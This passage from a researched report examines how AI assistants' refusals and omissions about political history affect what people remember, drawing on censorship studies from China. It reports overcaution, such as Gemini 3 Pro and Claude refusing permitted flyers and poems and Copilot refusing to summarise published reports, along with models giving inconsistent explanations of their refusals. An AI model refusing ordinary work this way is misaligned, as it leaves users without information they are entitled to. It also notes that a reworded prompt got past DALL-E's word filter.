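These requests were for flyers and poems, not historical facts, and the Board's own results varied with the type of request. When the researchers asked for an opinion on the same leaders and institutions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups of places. The difference for flyers therefore may not apply to questions about the past.

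The study is more useful as evidence of possible causes. Models sometimes cited local law when they refused. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king when it refused an Australian user, to whom the ban did not apply. Laws that punish criticism were strongly associated with refusals overall, but they don't explain every result. Taiwan protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, with the Claude models refusing most often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer against the president of Turkey, where insulting him is a crime, but none against Xi Jinping or the kings of Thailand and Cambodia.

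The models' explanations were unreliable. Some said they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board could not determine whether the cause was the training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these.

### Comparing the causes

State pressure is the best explanation for Alice's deleted answer, since the model had the facts and the company faced a legal threat. This explanation is weaker for companies based elsewhere. Governments can influence those companies' models indirectly, as Waight and colleagues showed for state media in the training data, but an answer that suits a government may have another cause.

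Company choices explain many of the refusals in the Oversight Board's test better than laws or training text do. Google developed both Gemini 3 Flash, which refused no flyers or poems, and Gemini 3 Pro, which refused 30% of those for restrictive places. Both models are subject to the same laws and probably learned from much of the same text, so the difference is more likely to come from post-training or other choices during development. It might be unintentional, because a model that has learned to avoid helping with illegal acts could also refuse to write a poem about a king.

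The main difficulty with historical omissions is telling whether they come from the language used or from scarce sources. The models had basic information about Popov, since they named him in about half of their answers in other languages, though more English text about him might make their English answers more complete. The Khmer results are partly similar, since the models did much better on Cambodia in English.

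Ortu and colleagues drew most of their material from English-language or Western academic sources and did not compare languages, so there is no evidence on whether the models would answer questions about Guinea better in French, its official language. If they did, language would be part of the problem. If their French answers were equally bad, there may be too little reliable text in either language, or too much of the available text may repeat what Sékou Touré's government said.

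Researchers could also test for missing knowledge by adding a short, accurate account of the event to the request. Suppose a model's museum label about a Guinean prison camp mentions "detainees" but not the people who died there. If the model includes the deaths once it has the account, it probably lacked the information or had trouble recalling it. If it still leaves them out, more documents would not solve the problem, and the developer would have to train the model to write about such events differently.

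## What an omission does to a reader's memory

The effect of an omission depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose an assistant describes the Beijing protests of 1989 and leaves out the killings. Someone who has never heard of the killings won't learn about them from the answer. Someone who read about them years ago already knows, but psychologists have found that hearing part of a familiar story can make the rest harder to recall. Experiments with AI-written history mainly concern the first kind of reader, and older research on memory concerns the second.

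### Readers who never knew

An omission harms the first reader more if people learn a lot from AI-written answers. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to measure this learning. In the first, 193 people in the United States read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half the texts came from ChatGPT and half from a blog post by experts. In the second, about 1,900 people read either ChatGPT's or Wikipedia's account of the strike and of student protests that began in California in 1968.

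In both experiments, people who had read ChatGPT's version answered more factual questions correctly than people who had read Wikipedia's. The effect size was d = 0.48 each time, which is close to what psychologists conventionally call a medium effect (0.5). Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Telling readers that an AI had written the text made no significant difference, and even those who read politically slanted versions learned more facts than Wikipedia's readers did. Karell and colleagues suspect this is because ChatGPT's texts were easier to read.

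The first experiment favoured ChatGPT because the researchers had given it the test questions and answers when they asked for the text. The second avoided this by using only questions whose answers appeared in every version. Both excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a text, and both tested readers immediately, so the results don't show what people who skim would learn or how long readers would remember what they learned.

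Karell and colleagues tested readers only on facts that every text contained. They did not remove a fact from one version to see what readers would then believe. Readers can't learn a fact from a text that omits it, but it is less clear whether they would look for it elsewhere. A clear, readable answer may satisfy them, whereas a refusal leaves their question open. But they at least learn the facts that a partial answer includes.

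Other experiments with AI text have measured opinion. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 people read about the same two events and then asked for their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate. On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of ChatGPT's default text averaged 3.57 and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47. The effect was small (d = 0.14). The ChatGPT texts were factually accurate, so the effect probably came from their emphasis and wording.

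*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Spiro, 2025) reports a wider range of effects from mock search pages about four disputed issues. Among its 2,004 participants, those who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes, intentions and policy preferences closer to the summary's position than those who saw no summary. Participants' familiarity with the issue and general trust in AI also affected the results.

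Neither experiment tested what readers remembered. The results suggest that a softened account of a massacre could change how people judge it, but they are no evidence that it makes anyone forget the deaths.

### How recalling one thing makes another harder to recall

Retrieval-induced forgetting is the finding that recalling part of some material makes the related, unrecalled part harder to remember. *Do public speeches induce "collective" forgetting?* (Stone, Luminet and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard experiment, which Anderson, Bjork and Bjork introduced in 1994. People first learn pairs of words, such as animal–cat, animal–dog, vegetable–pea and vegetable–broccoli. They then practise some of the pairs by completing prompts such as "animal–c___". Finally, they try to recall every animal and every vegetable.

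As expected, they remember "cat" best. But they recall "dog" less often than "pea" or "broccoli", even though they practised none of these three words. Fading from lack of practice alone would not explain this difference, because it would affect all three equally.

According to the most common explanation, the prompt for "cat" also brings "dog" to mind. To answer correctly, the person has to suppress "dog", and the suppression lasts for a while. Another explanation is that "cat" comes to mind first in the final test and interferes with recalling "dog". Psychologists still disagree about the mechanism, but they generally assume that the memory of "dog" still exists but is harder to reach, so a suitable reminder could bring it back.

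### From speaker to listener

In these experiments, the people who forgot had done the recalling themselves. An assistant's user mostly reads, so the more relevant question is whether one person's selective recall can make someone else forget. *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Koppel and Hirst, 2007) tested this with pairs of people who had studied the same material. One person recalled part of it aloud while the other listened, and both later wrote down what they remembered.

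The researchers compared two kinds of material that the speaker had not mentioned. Some was related to what the speaker had recalled, as "dog" is to "cat". The rest came from categories or episodes that the speaker had left out entirely.

The first experiment used 60 word pairs. Half the listeners rated how accurate the speaker's answers were, and the other half rated how smoothly the speaker gave them. The second experiment used a 503-word story about a boy's day, divided into episodes such as his walk to school. Speakers practised some events from an episode, such as picking up a girl called Jane on the way, and left out others. In the third experiment, pairs of people retold a longer version of the story together in their own words and were not told to check each other.

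| Experiment | Participants | Material | What listeners did | Extra forgetting of related material by listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | Word pairs | Rated accuracy | d = 0.43 |
| 1 | 38 | Word pairs | Rated smoothness | No significant effect |
| 2 | 56 | Story | Rated accuracy | d = 0.68 |
| 3 | 40 | Longer story | Talked freely | d = 1.26 |

Listeners who judged only how smoothly the speaker talked did not show the effect, although their speakers did. Cuc and colleagues argue that listeners forget in this way only when they silently recall the material along with the speaker, which they must do to check whether the speaker is right.

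The figure for free conversation may be too high. In the first two experiments, the researchers decided what the speaker would practise, but in the third, the participants chose what to mention. If two people discuss the walk to school and neither mentions an event, both may have forgotten it before they started talking. Cuc and colleagues checked that the related and unrelated events were about equally memorable to participants in general, but that check can't show what a particular pair had already forgotten.

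### When part of a story is worse than none

The central result is that listeners forgot an unmentioned item more often when the speaker discussed related matters than when the speaker avoided the whole topic. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Complex Relationship between Memory and Silence* gives a political example. Before invading Iraq in 2003, President George W. Bush argued that the country had weapons of mass destruction. If he later wanted people to forget that claim, discussing how the war came about without mentioning the weapons would have worked better than avoiding the subject altogether.

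The article covers a review by Stone, Coman and colleagues (2012), in *Toward a science of silence*, who classify silences by three factors:

- whether someone silently remembers what goes unsaid;
- whether the silence is intentional;
- whether the unsaid memory is related to what people are talking about.

The first factor can reduce forgetting. In the Association's example, a woman tells her mother about a date but keeps its romantic ending to herself. If she thinks about the ending while she talks, she may remember it longer than if she doesn't.

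The first and third factors probably matter most for an assistant's user. The user reads the same words whether a company planned the omission or the training data lacked the fact, so intention should have little effect on memory unless the user suspects the omission was deliberate.

A partial answer could weaken a reader's existing memory more than a refusal would, because it resembles a speaker leaving out a related item, whereas a refusal resembles a speaker avoiding the topic. This is an inference from experiments with people, and none of the experiments described here compared an assistant's partial answer with a refusal.

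The effect would probably not be strong for the central fact of a famous event. Cuc and colleagues caution that it may not occur when the parts of a story are closely connected, because earlier experiments found no retrieval-induced forgetting in people who had linked the items together as they studied. The protests in Beijing ended with the killings. A reader who knows this is likely to think of the killings on reading that the authorities "restored order", and thinking of them could preserve the memory. The effect seems more likely for a detail less closely connected to the rest of the story, such as a victim's name.

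However, fame alone may do little to protect a memory from being forgotten. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Item Strength on Retrieval-Induced Forgetting in Social Interaction*, found that listeners forgot common examples of a category but not uncommon ones. This fits the idea that a memory is suppressed only if it comes to mind easily enough to compete with others. *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation* (Coman, Manier and Hirst, 2009) reported the same kind of forgetting in people's own emotional and well-rehearsed memories of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

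Partial recall can also act as a reminder. In *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, Abel and Baeuml (2015) note that earlier research found both harmful and helpful effects of selective recall on individuals. Someone who learned about a massacre at school 20 years ago may be unlikely to recall it without help. Even an incomplete answer might bring back more of what they learned than it suppresses.

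The reader's attention matters too. Someone who skims an answer for a date is like the listeners who judged only smoothness, and may forget nothing. Comparing the answer with what one already knows involves the silent recall that led listeners to forget, but a reader who does this is also the most likely to notice that the killings are missing, which would bring the killings to mind.

A refusal also differs from ordinary silence because the user has just asked about the event. Someone who types "How many people did soldiers kill in Beijing in June 1989?" has recalled the killings before the assistant replies. If it refuses, the user may also wonder why and think about the event for longer. This could widen the difference between how much users forget after a refusal and after a partial answer. To test whether a partial answer does the most damage to memory, researchers could teach people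 about an unfamiliar event, show them a partial answer, a refusal or nothing a week later, and test their memory some weeks after that.

### A king's speech and the limits of the laboratory

Stone, Luminet and colleagues list studies that found the effect on listeners with word pairs, stories, science articles and personal memories. William Hirst, who worked on the 2007 study, co-wrote many of these studies, but Chu and colleagues, at a Chinese university, also found the effect with common words.

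How long the effect lasts is much less certain. Cuc and colleagues tested memory after a 5-minute gap in their first experiment and a 20-minute gap in their second. To change collective memory, the effect would have to last for years or be renewed by repeated partial accounts.

Stone, Luminet and colleagues looked for a longer-lasting effect outside the laboratory. On 21 July 2012, King Albert II of Belgium gave a televised speech for the country's national day. A week before the speech and again a week after, the researchers asked the same people to list six facts or issues on each of four subjects: the economy, the conflict between Dutch and French speakers, the status of Brussels, and Belgian history. The researchers did not know what the king would say but expected him to cover only some of these subjects. He spoke about the economy and the language conflict.

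Of the 316 people who answered the first survey, 92 also answered the second, and 35 of those had followed the speech. Before the speech, participants listed about 5.4 facts per subject, with no significant difference between the subjects the king later discussed and the others. Afterwards, the 16 French speakers who had followed it listed an average of 3.03 facts on the subjects he had discussed, about 1.3 fewer than on the other two (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 2.1). French speakers who had not followed the speech showed no such loss.

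The 19 Dutch speakers who had followed it didn't either. Stone, Luminet and colleagues think this may be because many Dutch speakers saw the king as closer to the French-speaking community. They cite an experiment by Coman and Hirst in which listeners were more likely to forget when the speaker belonged to their own social group. People may have more reason to recall a shared past along with a speaker from their own group.

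The evidence from the speech is weak, though. The researchers had not planned to compare the language groups, and their test did not establish a difference between them (p = 0.17). They analysed the groups separately anyway and describe the study as exploratory. People also chose whether to follow the speech. Overall, participants listed fewer facts in the second survey, perhaps because some thought they should not repeat themselves.

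Participants in the study listed whatever came to mind about the economy, so a shorter list does not show that they had forgotten a particular event the king left out. If the result is real, the effect can last a week.

Trusting a speaker is different from sharing a group with them, and trust could affect readers in two opposite ways. Cuc and colleagues suggest that listeners who assume they are hearing the truth may not bother to check it. By that reasoning, a user who fully trusts an assistant would do less silent recall and so be less prone to this kind of forgetting. But the same user would probably be quicker to accept a partial answer as complete. In a book chapter on selective silence, Charles Stone, who led the Belgian study, argues that the context creates only the potential for forgetting. No forgetting should occur if the listener doesn't do the necessary mental work.

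It is also unclear whether people treat an assistant as a member of their own group, as an outsider, or as something more like a reference book. An assistant that writes in the user's language and dialect might seem more like a group member, but the experiments described here all used human speakers, so they didn't test this.

### How groups come to forget the same things

A memory becomes less collective when many people lose the same part of it. If each person forgot a different fact, they could still remind one another. In *Mnemonic convergence in social networks*, Coman, Momennejad and colleagues (2016) used fourteen groups of ten people to study how conversation makes memories more alike.

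In Princeton University's *Sharing stories synchronizes group memories* (2016), 140 participants read about four fictional volunteers for the Peace Corps, an American aid programme, and wrote down what they remembered. Each then had three two-and-a-half-minute typed conversations with different members of their group and wrote down their memories again. After the conversations, members of a group remembered more of the same details and also tended to forget the same ones.

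To measure how similar a group's memories are, researchers compare every pair of people in it. In one version of the calculation, they add the number of items both people remembered to the number both forgot, then divide by the total number of items. If two people read ten facts about a protest, and both remember the same five and forget the same two, their similarity is (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7. The group's score is the average over all pairs.

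*An experimental study of the formation of collective memories in social networks* (Geana, Duker and Coman, 2019) used this measure with nine groups of 16 students. Scores rose by 0.089 in groups whose members talked mainly within small clusters and by 0.040 in the other groups. Average recall also rose slightly, from 66% of the story before the conversations to 69% afterwards. The students' memories became more alike without shrinking overall, so some of the similarity probably came from students reminding each other of parts of the story.

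Clustering had opposite effects in two studies. In the 2016 study, members' memories became more alike in groups with less clustering. Momennejad (2022) explains in *Collective minds* that this happened because fewer steps separated the members. Geana and colleagues found the opposite, but in their clustered groups, the people who linked two clusters talked first, so they could carry details from one cluster into later conversations in another.

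Momennejad, Duker and Coman (2019) tested the effect of order directly in *Bridge ties bind collective memories*. On a slightly different measure, similarity rose by 0.22 when the conversations between clusters came first and by 0.18 when they came last. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

These groups were small and anonymous, most of their members were recruited at Princeton, and everyone had just read the same text. In a real population, people start with different knowledge and hear about an event from many sources. One person's influence also fades with distance. Geana and colleagues cite earlier work in which both the strengthening of mentioned facts and the forgetting of unmentioned ones spread no further than three steps from the person who started it.

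A source that addresses everyone can influence more people's memories. In an experiment Momennejad describes, people in 12-member groups heard a speaker endorse some of a set of statements. The speech changed how easily those statements came to mind, and later conversations amplified the change. Coman, Kolling and colleagues (2012) found in *Mnemonic convergence* that a public figure's influence on memory spread in conversations between people with similar attitudes.

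A widely used assistant resembles that speaker in that it talks directly to each of its users. If it gave them all the same partial account, they could forget the same facts without ever talking to one another. But because its answers vary, one user's answer might leave out the number of deaths and another's might leave out who gave the order, and a conversation between the two users could restore both facts.

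## What censorship has done to what populations know

The best evidence on how silence affects a whole population comes from older forms of censorship, and most of it concerns China. Researchers have given Chinese students a way around the national firewall and tracked what people read before and after the government blocked a popular website. Usually, few people looked for what the censors had hidden. But sometimes a new block or a crisis led many people to look, and some went on to read about suppressed history.

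### Fear, friction and flooding

In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts distinguishes three means of censorship:

- *fear*, when the threat of punishment stops people from publishing or seeking information;
- *friction*, when censors make information slower, more expensive or more awkward to get;
- *flooding*, when they publish so much other material that people are less likely to come across it.

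Fear works best on a few people whom a government can watch closely, such as journalists. Threatening everyone takes a lot of resources, and people can infer from the threats that there is something to find. In an interview with Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, Roberts explains that visible censorship can draw people towards the banned information. Friction and flooding are easier to miss, because a slow page may just have a technical fault and a news site full of stories about a new railway looks like any other.

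The Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports tools against censorship, points out in its account of friction that neither method makes information impossible to find. Roberts thinks the methods work because most internet users are impatient. People's willingness to search also depends on what they expect to find. Someone looking for a missing relative will put up with slow pages and dead links because the answer matters so much to them, but someone who has never heard of a massacre sees no reason to spend even a minute searching for it.

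### Free access that few students used

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when students in China get free access to the uncensored internet. At the time, software for getting around the Great Firewall was free or cost up to $25 a month, but only about 3% of Chinese internet users regularly bought it. In late 2015, the two economists recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing. They set aside the 331 who already used such software and randomly chose about two-thirds of the rest to receive one of the best products free for 18 months.

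Only 55% of the students who received free access and nothing else activated it, despite repeated reminders. By comparison, 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account in the same way activated it within a week, so a general slowness to claim gifts does not explain the low uptake. Even among the students who actively used the software, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites.

Chen and Yang argue that the students underestimated what they were missing. The students knew that censors cut the domestic news (fewer than 1% said they were unaware of it), but thought foreign newspapers would add little. Fear was probably not the main deterrent, since 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the software at least once to visit pornographic sites, even though they knew it logged their browsing.

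To see whether this could change, the researchers also encouraged a randomly chosen group of the students with free access to read blocked news. For two months, they sent these students newsletters about blocked news sites and how foreign and domestic outlets often report sensitive events differently. The newsletters had almost no effect. For the next two months, the students could take four short quizzes and earn $2.50 for each correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition. Those who had activated the software now read the site for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and the group kept reading after the payments stopped. When the free subscription ended, about 23% of the group paid to renew it.

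"We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. His own experiment suggests that this isn't enough, because its newsletters told participants where to look.

By April 2017, the encouraged students knew more than the others about what the censors had removed. On average, they correctly answered about 0.9 more of the seven questions on recent censored events. They did no better on events that the Chinese media had covered. They were also 42.4% more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014, and 13.7% more likely to have heard of foreign ones such as the Arab Spring. Almost no one claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up, so the students weren't saying yes to every name.

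Chen and Yang think the students learned about the older protests from Wikipedia, which they had begun to read more. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing historical memory. The Chinese protests Chen and Yang asked about were all recent, so the results are only indirect evidence about knowledge of events such as the famine of 1959 to 1961.

### How far the knowledge spread

Chen and Yang compared roommates to measure how often informed students told others what they had learned. For the average news event, a student who knew about it passed the knowledge to a given roommate without access about 11.8% of the time. The rate was higher for big stories such as the Panama Papers, a leak of documents on offshore companies that implicated relatives of Chinese leaders. Among students with neither access nor an informed roommate, 56% could answer a question about the leak, compared with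 78% of those with one roommate in the encouraged group.

Chen and Yang suggest several reasons why conversation spread so little knowledge. The uninformed students didn't know what to ask, so the informed ones had to raise the subject, which might have felt risky. The informed students tended to assume that everyone else already knew. The students who had used the software before the experiment mostly roomed with one another, so their knowledge reached few new people.

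The researchers then simulated what would happen if every student received the software. Free access alone raised the share who knew about the Panama Papers by only 3 percentage points. Adding the encouragement raised it by another 30 points, to 98%. The simulation assumed that the government would not respond, but it probably would if millions of people suddenly began reading foreign news.

The participants were also unusual. Most attended one of China's best universities, and about a quarter dropped out before the final survey. Chen and Yang point out that studying elite students could bias the estimates in either direction, since they are more curious than most people but also better informed to begin with.

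### The pages people never looked for

Students with little interest in foreign news can still learn from what they come across by chance. Roberts and her fellow political scientist Jennifer Pan used China's sudden block of Chinese-language Wikipedia on 19 May 2015 to measure how much people had been learning this way. Censors had been blocking individual pages, including those on the Tiananmen protests, until Wikipedia began encrypting all its traffic and they could no longer see which page a person was opening.

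Views of Chinese Wikipedia fell from 664,694 in the hour before the block to 421,663 in the hour after it. The lost views had come from mainland China, while readers in places like Taiwan and Hong Kong continued as before. Pan and Roberts could therefore estimate, page by page, what mainland readers had been reading and whether the site's homepage had led them there.

On the day of the block, for example, the homepage featured an article on the American one-dollar coin. The article had about 10 views an hour the day before and 150 in the hour before the block, so the homepage had added about 140. After the block it had about 25 views an hour, and the next day, when the homepage no longer featured it, about 5. The homepage had therefore added about 20 views an hour from outside the mainland, which leaves about 120 from inside it. Since the block removed about 125 views an hour in all, only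 about 5 had come from mainland readers who looked for the article themselves.

Pan and Roberts estimate that 42% of the lost views across the whole site were chance encounters of this kind. When mainland readers chose their own topics, they mostly looked up entertainment and science, but the homepage led them to politics and history. The homepage accounted for about 8% of mainland views of pages about video games, 42% for the Chinese Communist Party and 48% for the Tang dynasty.

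These shares depend on what the homepage happened to feature on one day, and a page view doesn't show that anyone remembered the page. The most sensitive articles were already blocked, so readers mostly lost access to ordinary history that afternoon. They could still use Baidu Baike, the censored Chinese encyclopedia, but it could replace only the articles on subjects they thought to look up.

### What new textbooks changed

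Schools can reach people who would never search for anything political. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new politics textbooks for high schools, and provinces adopted them in different years, so students of almost the same age studied different books. The economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues, including Chen and Yang, surveyed students at Peking University to compare the two groups. Those who had studied the new books had more favourable views of how China is governed and were more sceptical of free markets.

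This is good evidence that an official account can change beliefs in ways that last beyond school. It is weaker evidence about silence, because Cantoni and colleagues measured attitudes, not whether students knew about events the books left out. The new textbooks also resemble flooding more than friction, since they gave students an approved account without making other accounts harder to find. Chen and Yang calculate that uncensored news changed the minds of a larger share of students than the textbooks did, in a very similar group. If so, reading other sources later can at least partly reverse the effects of a censored education.

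### When a block sends people looking

In all of these cases, most people accepted what they were given, but the block on Instagram had a different result. China suddenly blocked the photo-sharing site on 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, tracked the effects using app rankings, Wikipedia page views and millions of social media posts. They found that the block led millions of people to get a virtual private network (VPN), which gets around the firewall by connecting through a computer abroad.

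Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, says in its summary of the study that one VPN app rose from 1,229th to 6th in China's iPhone download rankings in a single day. By 30 September, four of the country's 50 most popular free apps were VPNs, according to ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram*.

Instagram users who got VPNs to get their photographs back could also reach every other blocked site. Many joined Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Although they had shown no interest in politics before, they began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia and follow Chinese activists. Hobbs and Roberts call this a "gateway effect". It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes people want to see that very thing.

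According to Lantern's summary, 53% of active Instagram users, or between 8 and 16 million people, kept their access, so the block still cut off nearly half. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when censors suddenly take away something that people use all the time and can't easily replace. The Wikipedia block eight months later was just as sudden, but Pan and Roberts note that VPN downloads did not rise. This may be because readers could get most everyday facts from Baidu Baike.

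Chen and Yang's experiment also contains a small example of the Streisand effect. In April 2016, China blocked the website of *The Economist* over its coverage of the country's leaders. Students in the experiment who noticed the block spent significantly more time reading the magazine. Yet students with the same software had largely ignored newspapers that China had blocked years earlier.

### Suppressed history during the 2020 lockdowns

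A crisis can also lead people to get around censorship, even without any new block. After Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January 2020, many people in China wanted more news about the coronavirus than official sources provided. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the number of people posting on Twitter in Chinese from locations in China rose by about 40% and later stayed about 10% above its earlier level. Views of Chinese Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million a day in December to 13.9 million during the lockdown.

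Some of this reading was unrelated to the virus. Chang and colleagues compared views of three groups of Wikipedia pages with views of the rest of the site, and did the same for four other languages. In the table, 1 means that views of a group changed in line with the rest of Wikipedia in that language.

| Language | Pages the government had once blocked | Past leaders | Current leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
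| Chinese | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.86 |
| Persian | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Russian | not measured | 0.90 | 1.73 |
| German | not measured | 1.21 | 2.36 |
| Italian | not measured | 1.17 | 3.29 |

Interest in current leaders grew in most of these languages, as expected in an emergency. In Chinese, interest in past leaders and formerly blocked pages grew too, and the page on the "June 4 Incident", the Chinese name for the Tiananmen killings, also gained readers. Since views of Chinese Wikipedia as a whole rose about 9%, views of the formerly blocked pages rose roughly 25% (1.09 × 1.15 = 1.25). The German and Italian increases for past leaders came in short spikes that did not coincide with the lockdowns. In Iran, which had already stopped blocking parts of Wikipedia, the formerly blocked pages drew no special interest. This supports the idea that people in China were catching up on material the firewall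 had blocked.

The Wikipedia data record a page's language but not the reader's country, so some of the extra readers may have been in Taiwan or Hong Kong. The numbers are also small for a country of China's size. Chang and colleagues roughly estimate that the crisis brought 320,000 new users to Twitter, about one for every 2,250 of the 721 million people online in China in 2016. But a year later, almost 90% of the mainland accounts that had started following activists, foreign news agencies or independent commentators still followed such accounts.

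It is also unclear what the new readers concluded. Surveys found that support for the Communist Party rose during the same months, perhaps because people approved of its response to the virus.

### Which pattern an assistant's silence resembles

An assistant's refusal is visible, as the Instagram block was, so it could make people curious or send them elsewhere. But someone whose assistant won't discuss the Tiananmen killings can still use it for homework and recipes, so they don't need a VPN to keep up a daily habit. Losing the whole assistant would be more like the Instagram block. Pan and Xu note that China began blocking access to ChatGPT in February 2023.

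A person who gets a refusal has one advantage over most of Chen and Yang's students because they already wanted to know something. How they interpret the refusal probably matters. If an assistant says the law prevents it from answering, the user learns that someone is hiding something. "Beyond my current scope" sounds more like a technical limit and may provoke less curiosity. Fear can also deter users from asking again if a service suspends people who repeatedly ask forbidden questions, as TC260's rules required in China.

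An omission is more like the loss of Wikipedia's homepage. Suppose someone who has never heard of the killings asks an assistant what China was like in the 1980s. A full answer would tell them about an event they could not have looked up by name. If the answer leaves out the killings, they have no reason to search further. If the assistant gives an approved account instead, it adds a form of flooding. A false answer works more like friction because, as Pan and Xu point out, it makes the correct information harder to obtain.

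These comparisons suggest that refusals will lead some people to look further, but omissions will lead very few to do so. This is an inference from how people responded to blocked websites, and the proportions could be quite different for assistants.

### A calculation for a whole population

A simple model shows how much these differences could matter. It refines the rough estimate in the first section by separating people who already know about an event from people who look further after a refusal. The share of a population that ends up knowing about the event is:

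share who know = k + (1 − k) × a × (1 − r × (1 − s))

Here k is the share of people who know about the event from other sources, and a is the share of the rest who would learn about it from an assistant that always answered. The assistant refuses a share r of those people, and a share s of those refused look further and find the answer.

Suppose that k is 5%, a is 50% and s is 10%, all invented values, and that r is 36%, DeepSeek's refusal rate in Pan and Xu's audit. If the assistant never refused, 52.5% of the population would know about the event (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5). With refusals, the share is 37% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.676).

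| Already know | Know if the assistant never refuses | Know if it refuses 36% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 37.1% | 15.4 points |
| 40% | 70% | 60.3% | 9.7 points |

At the same refusal rate, an AI assistant does less harm where more people already know about the event it won't discuss. If it refused to discuss the Holocaust, most German adults would still know about it because they learned about it at school.

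Wrong answers make the loss larger. In Pan and Xu's audit, another 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate. If 5% of people already know the answer and nobody who gets an inaccurate reply looks further, the share who end up knowing it falls from 37% to 27%.

The same average refusal rate can also lead to very different outcomes. The 37% assumes that the assistant refuses 36% of questions about each event. If it instead refuses all questions about 36% of events and answers all questions about the others, the average across events is still 37%, but about 10% of the population would know about each refused event and 52.5% about each of the others. The second case is worse for collective memory because some events almost disappear from it, and asking again doesn't help.

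Conversation does little to close the gap. Suppose each person talks to three others, and anyone who knows about the event passes it on 11.8% of the time, the rate among Chen and Yang's roommates. After one round, the share who know rises from 37% to 45% with refusals, and from 52.5% to 61% without them. The difference is still about 16 points, because a better-informed population has more people who can tell others. The model ignores that conversation can also make groups forget the same things.

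### The numbers that are missing

Of the four inputs, only the refusal rate was measured on assistants, and even that may not apply here. Pan and Xu mostly asked about suppressed subjects by name. People who have never heard of an event can't do that, so they would have to learn about it by asking a broader question, which an assistant may be less likely to refuse and more likely to answer without mentioning the event. The rate was also measured on only one model at one time.

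The share who look further after a refusal, s, is unknown. Two figures from studies of older censorship might serve as rough limits. Fewer than 5% of the active users in Chen and Yang's experiment regularly read foreign news without encouragement, while 53% of Instagram's users got around the block. If s were 5%, 36% of the population would end up knowing about the event, compared with 44% if s were 53%. Neither figure describes people whose assistant has just refused to answer a question, so the true value could lie outside this range.

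If an omission replaced each refusal and only 1% of readers looked further, the result would be just under 36%, almost the same as when 5% look further after a refusal. A visible refusal therefore protects a population's knowledge only if a substantial share of people respond by looking further.

A survey of a random sample could measure how many people already know about an event, though in some countries people may be afraid to answer honestly. It is harder to find out how many would learn about it from an assistant, because even the number of people who ask assistants about history is unknown.

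The model also compares an assistant that refuses with one that always answers. Even the assistant that refuses looks helpful compared with having no assistant, since it raises the share of people who know about the event from 5% to 37%. That holds only if people would not have learned about the event in some other way. If 40% of those who didn't know would have found out from a search engine or a library book, 43% of the population would have known without assistants, and a refusing assistant that replaced those sources would have left fewer people informed.

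## When silence is defensible, and how it can be made visible

An assistant sometimes has a good reason not to answer, even though a refusal can leave people ignorant of an event. The usual reasons are that an answer would spread genocide denial, take sides in a live dispute, break a local law, expose a private person or go beyond the evidence. Each can justify leaving something out of an answer, but seldom justifies leaving out the event itself.

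### Refusing to endorse and refusing to describe

Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that the Germans used the gas chambers at Auschwitz only to disinfect clothes, and another asks what Holocaust deniers say about the gas chambers. An assistant can decline to write the essay without withholding any fact. If it also refuses to describe the deniers' claims, it withholds the evidence against them, and the second user may turn to the deniers' own websites.

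*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, proposes a similarly narrow limit. Based on a UN treaty on civil and political rights, it suggests that AI standards should stop systems from producing or promoting Holocaust denial and antisemitic claims, but avoid regulating other information about the Holocaust.

Simple filters are bad at keeping to such a limit. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E filtered the word "Holocaust", but a request for a picture of atrocities against Jews in the 20th century got past the filter and produced misleading images. Language models can do better. In a few small experiments, ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot recognised the disinfection claim as false but did not always spot partly false claims, such as that every Nazi camp had gas chambers. A student could easily believe that in good faith and would need a correction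 rather than a refusal.

The distinction also applies to current disputes. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarise two published reports on Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content", and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok complied. Copilot could have attributed the claims to the reports without judging whether they were true. One user's experience doesn't show how often this happens, but the other assistants' answers make it unlikely that a law required the refusal.

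A government's objection does not by itself make a historical question open. Turkey rejects the word "genocide" for the killing of the Armenians, but an assistant that avoided the word could still describe the deportations, the massacres and the number of dead. If it left those out too, it would be refusing to describe the event, which goes further than declining to judge it.

### When a law forbids the answer

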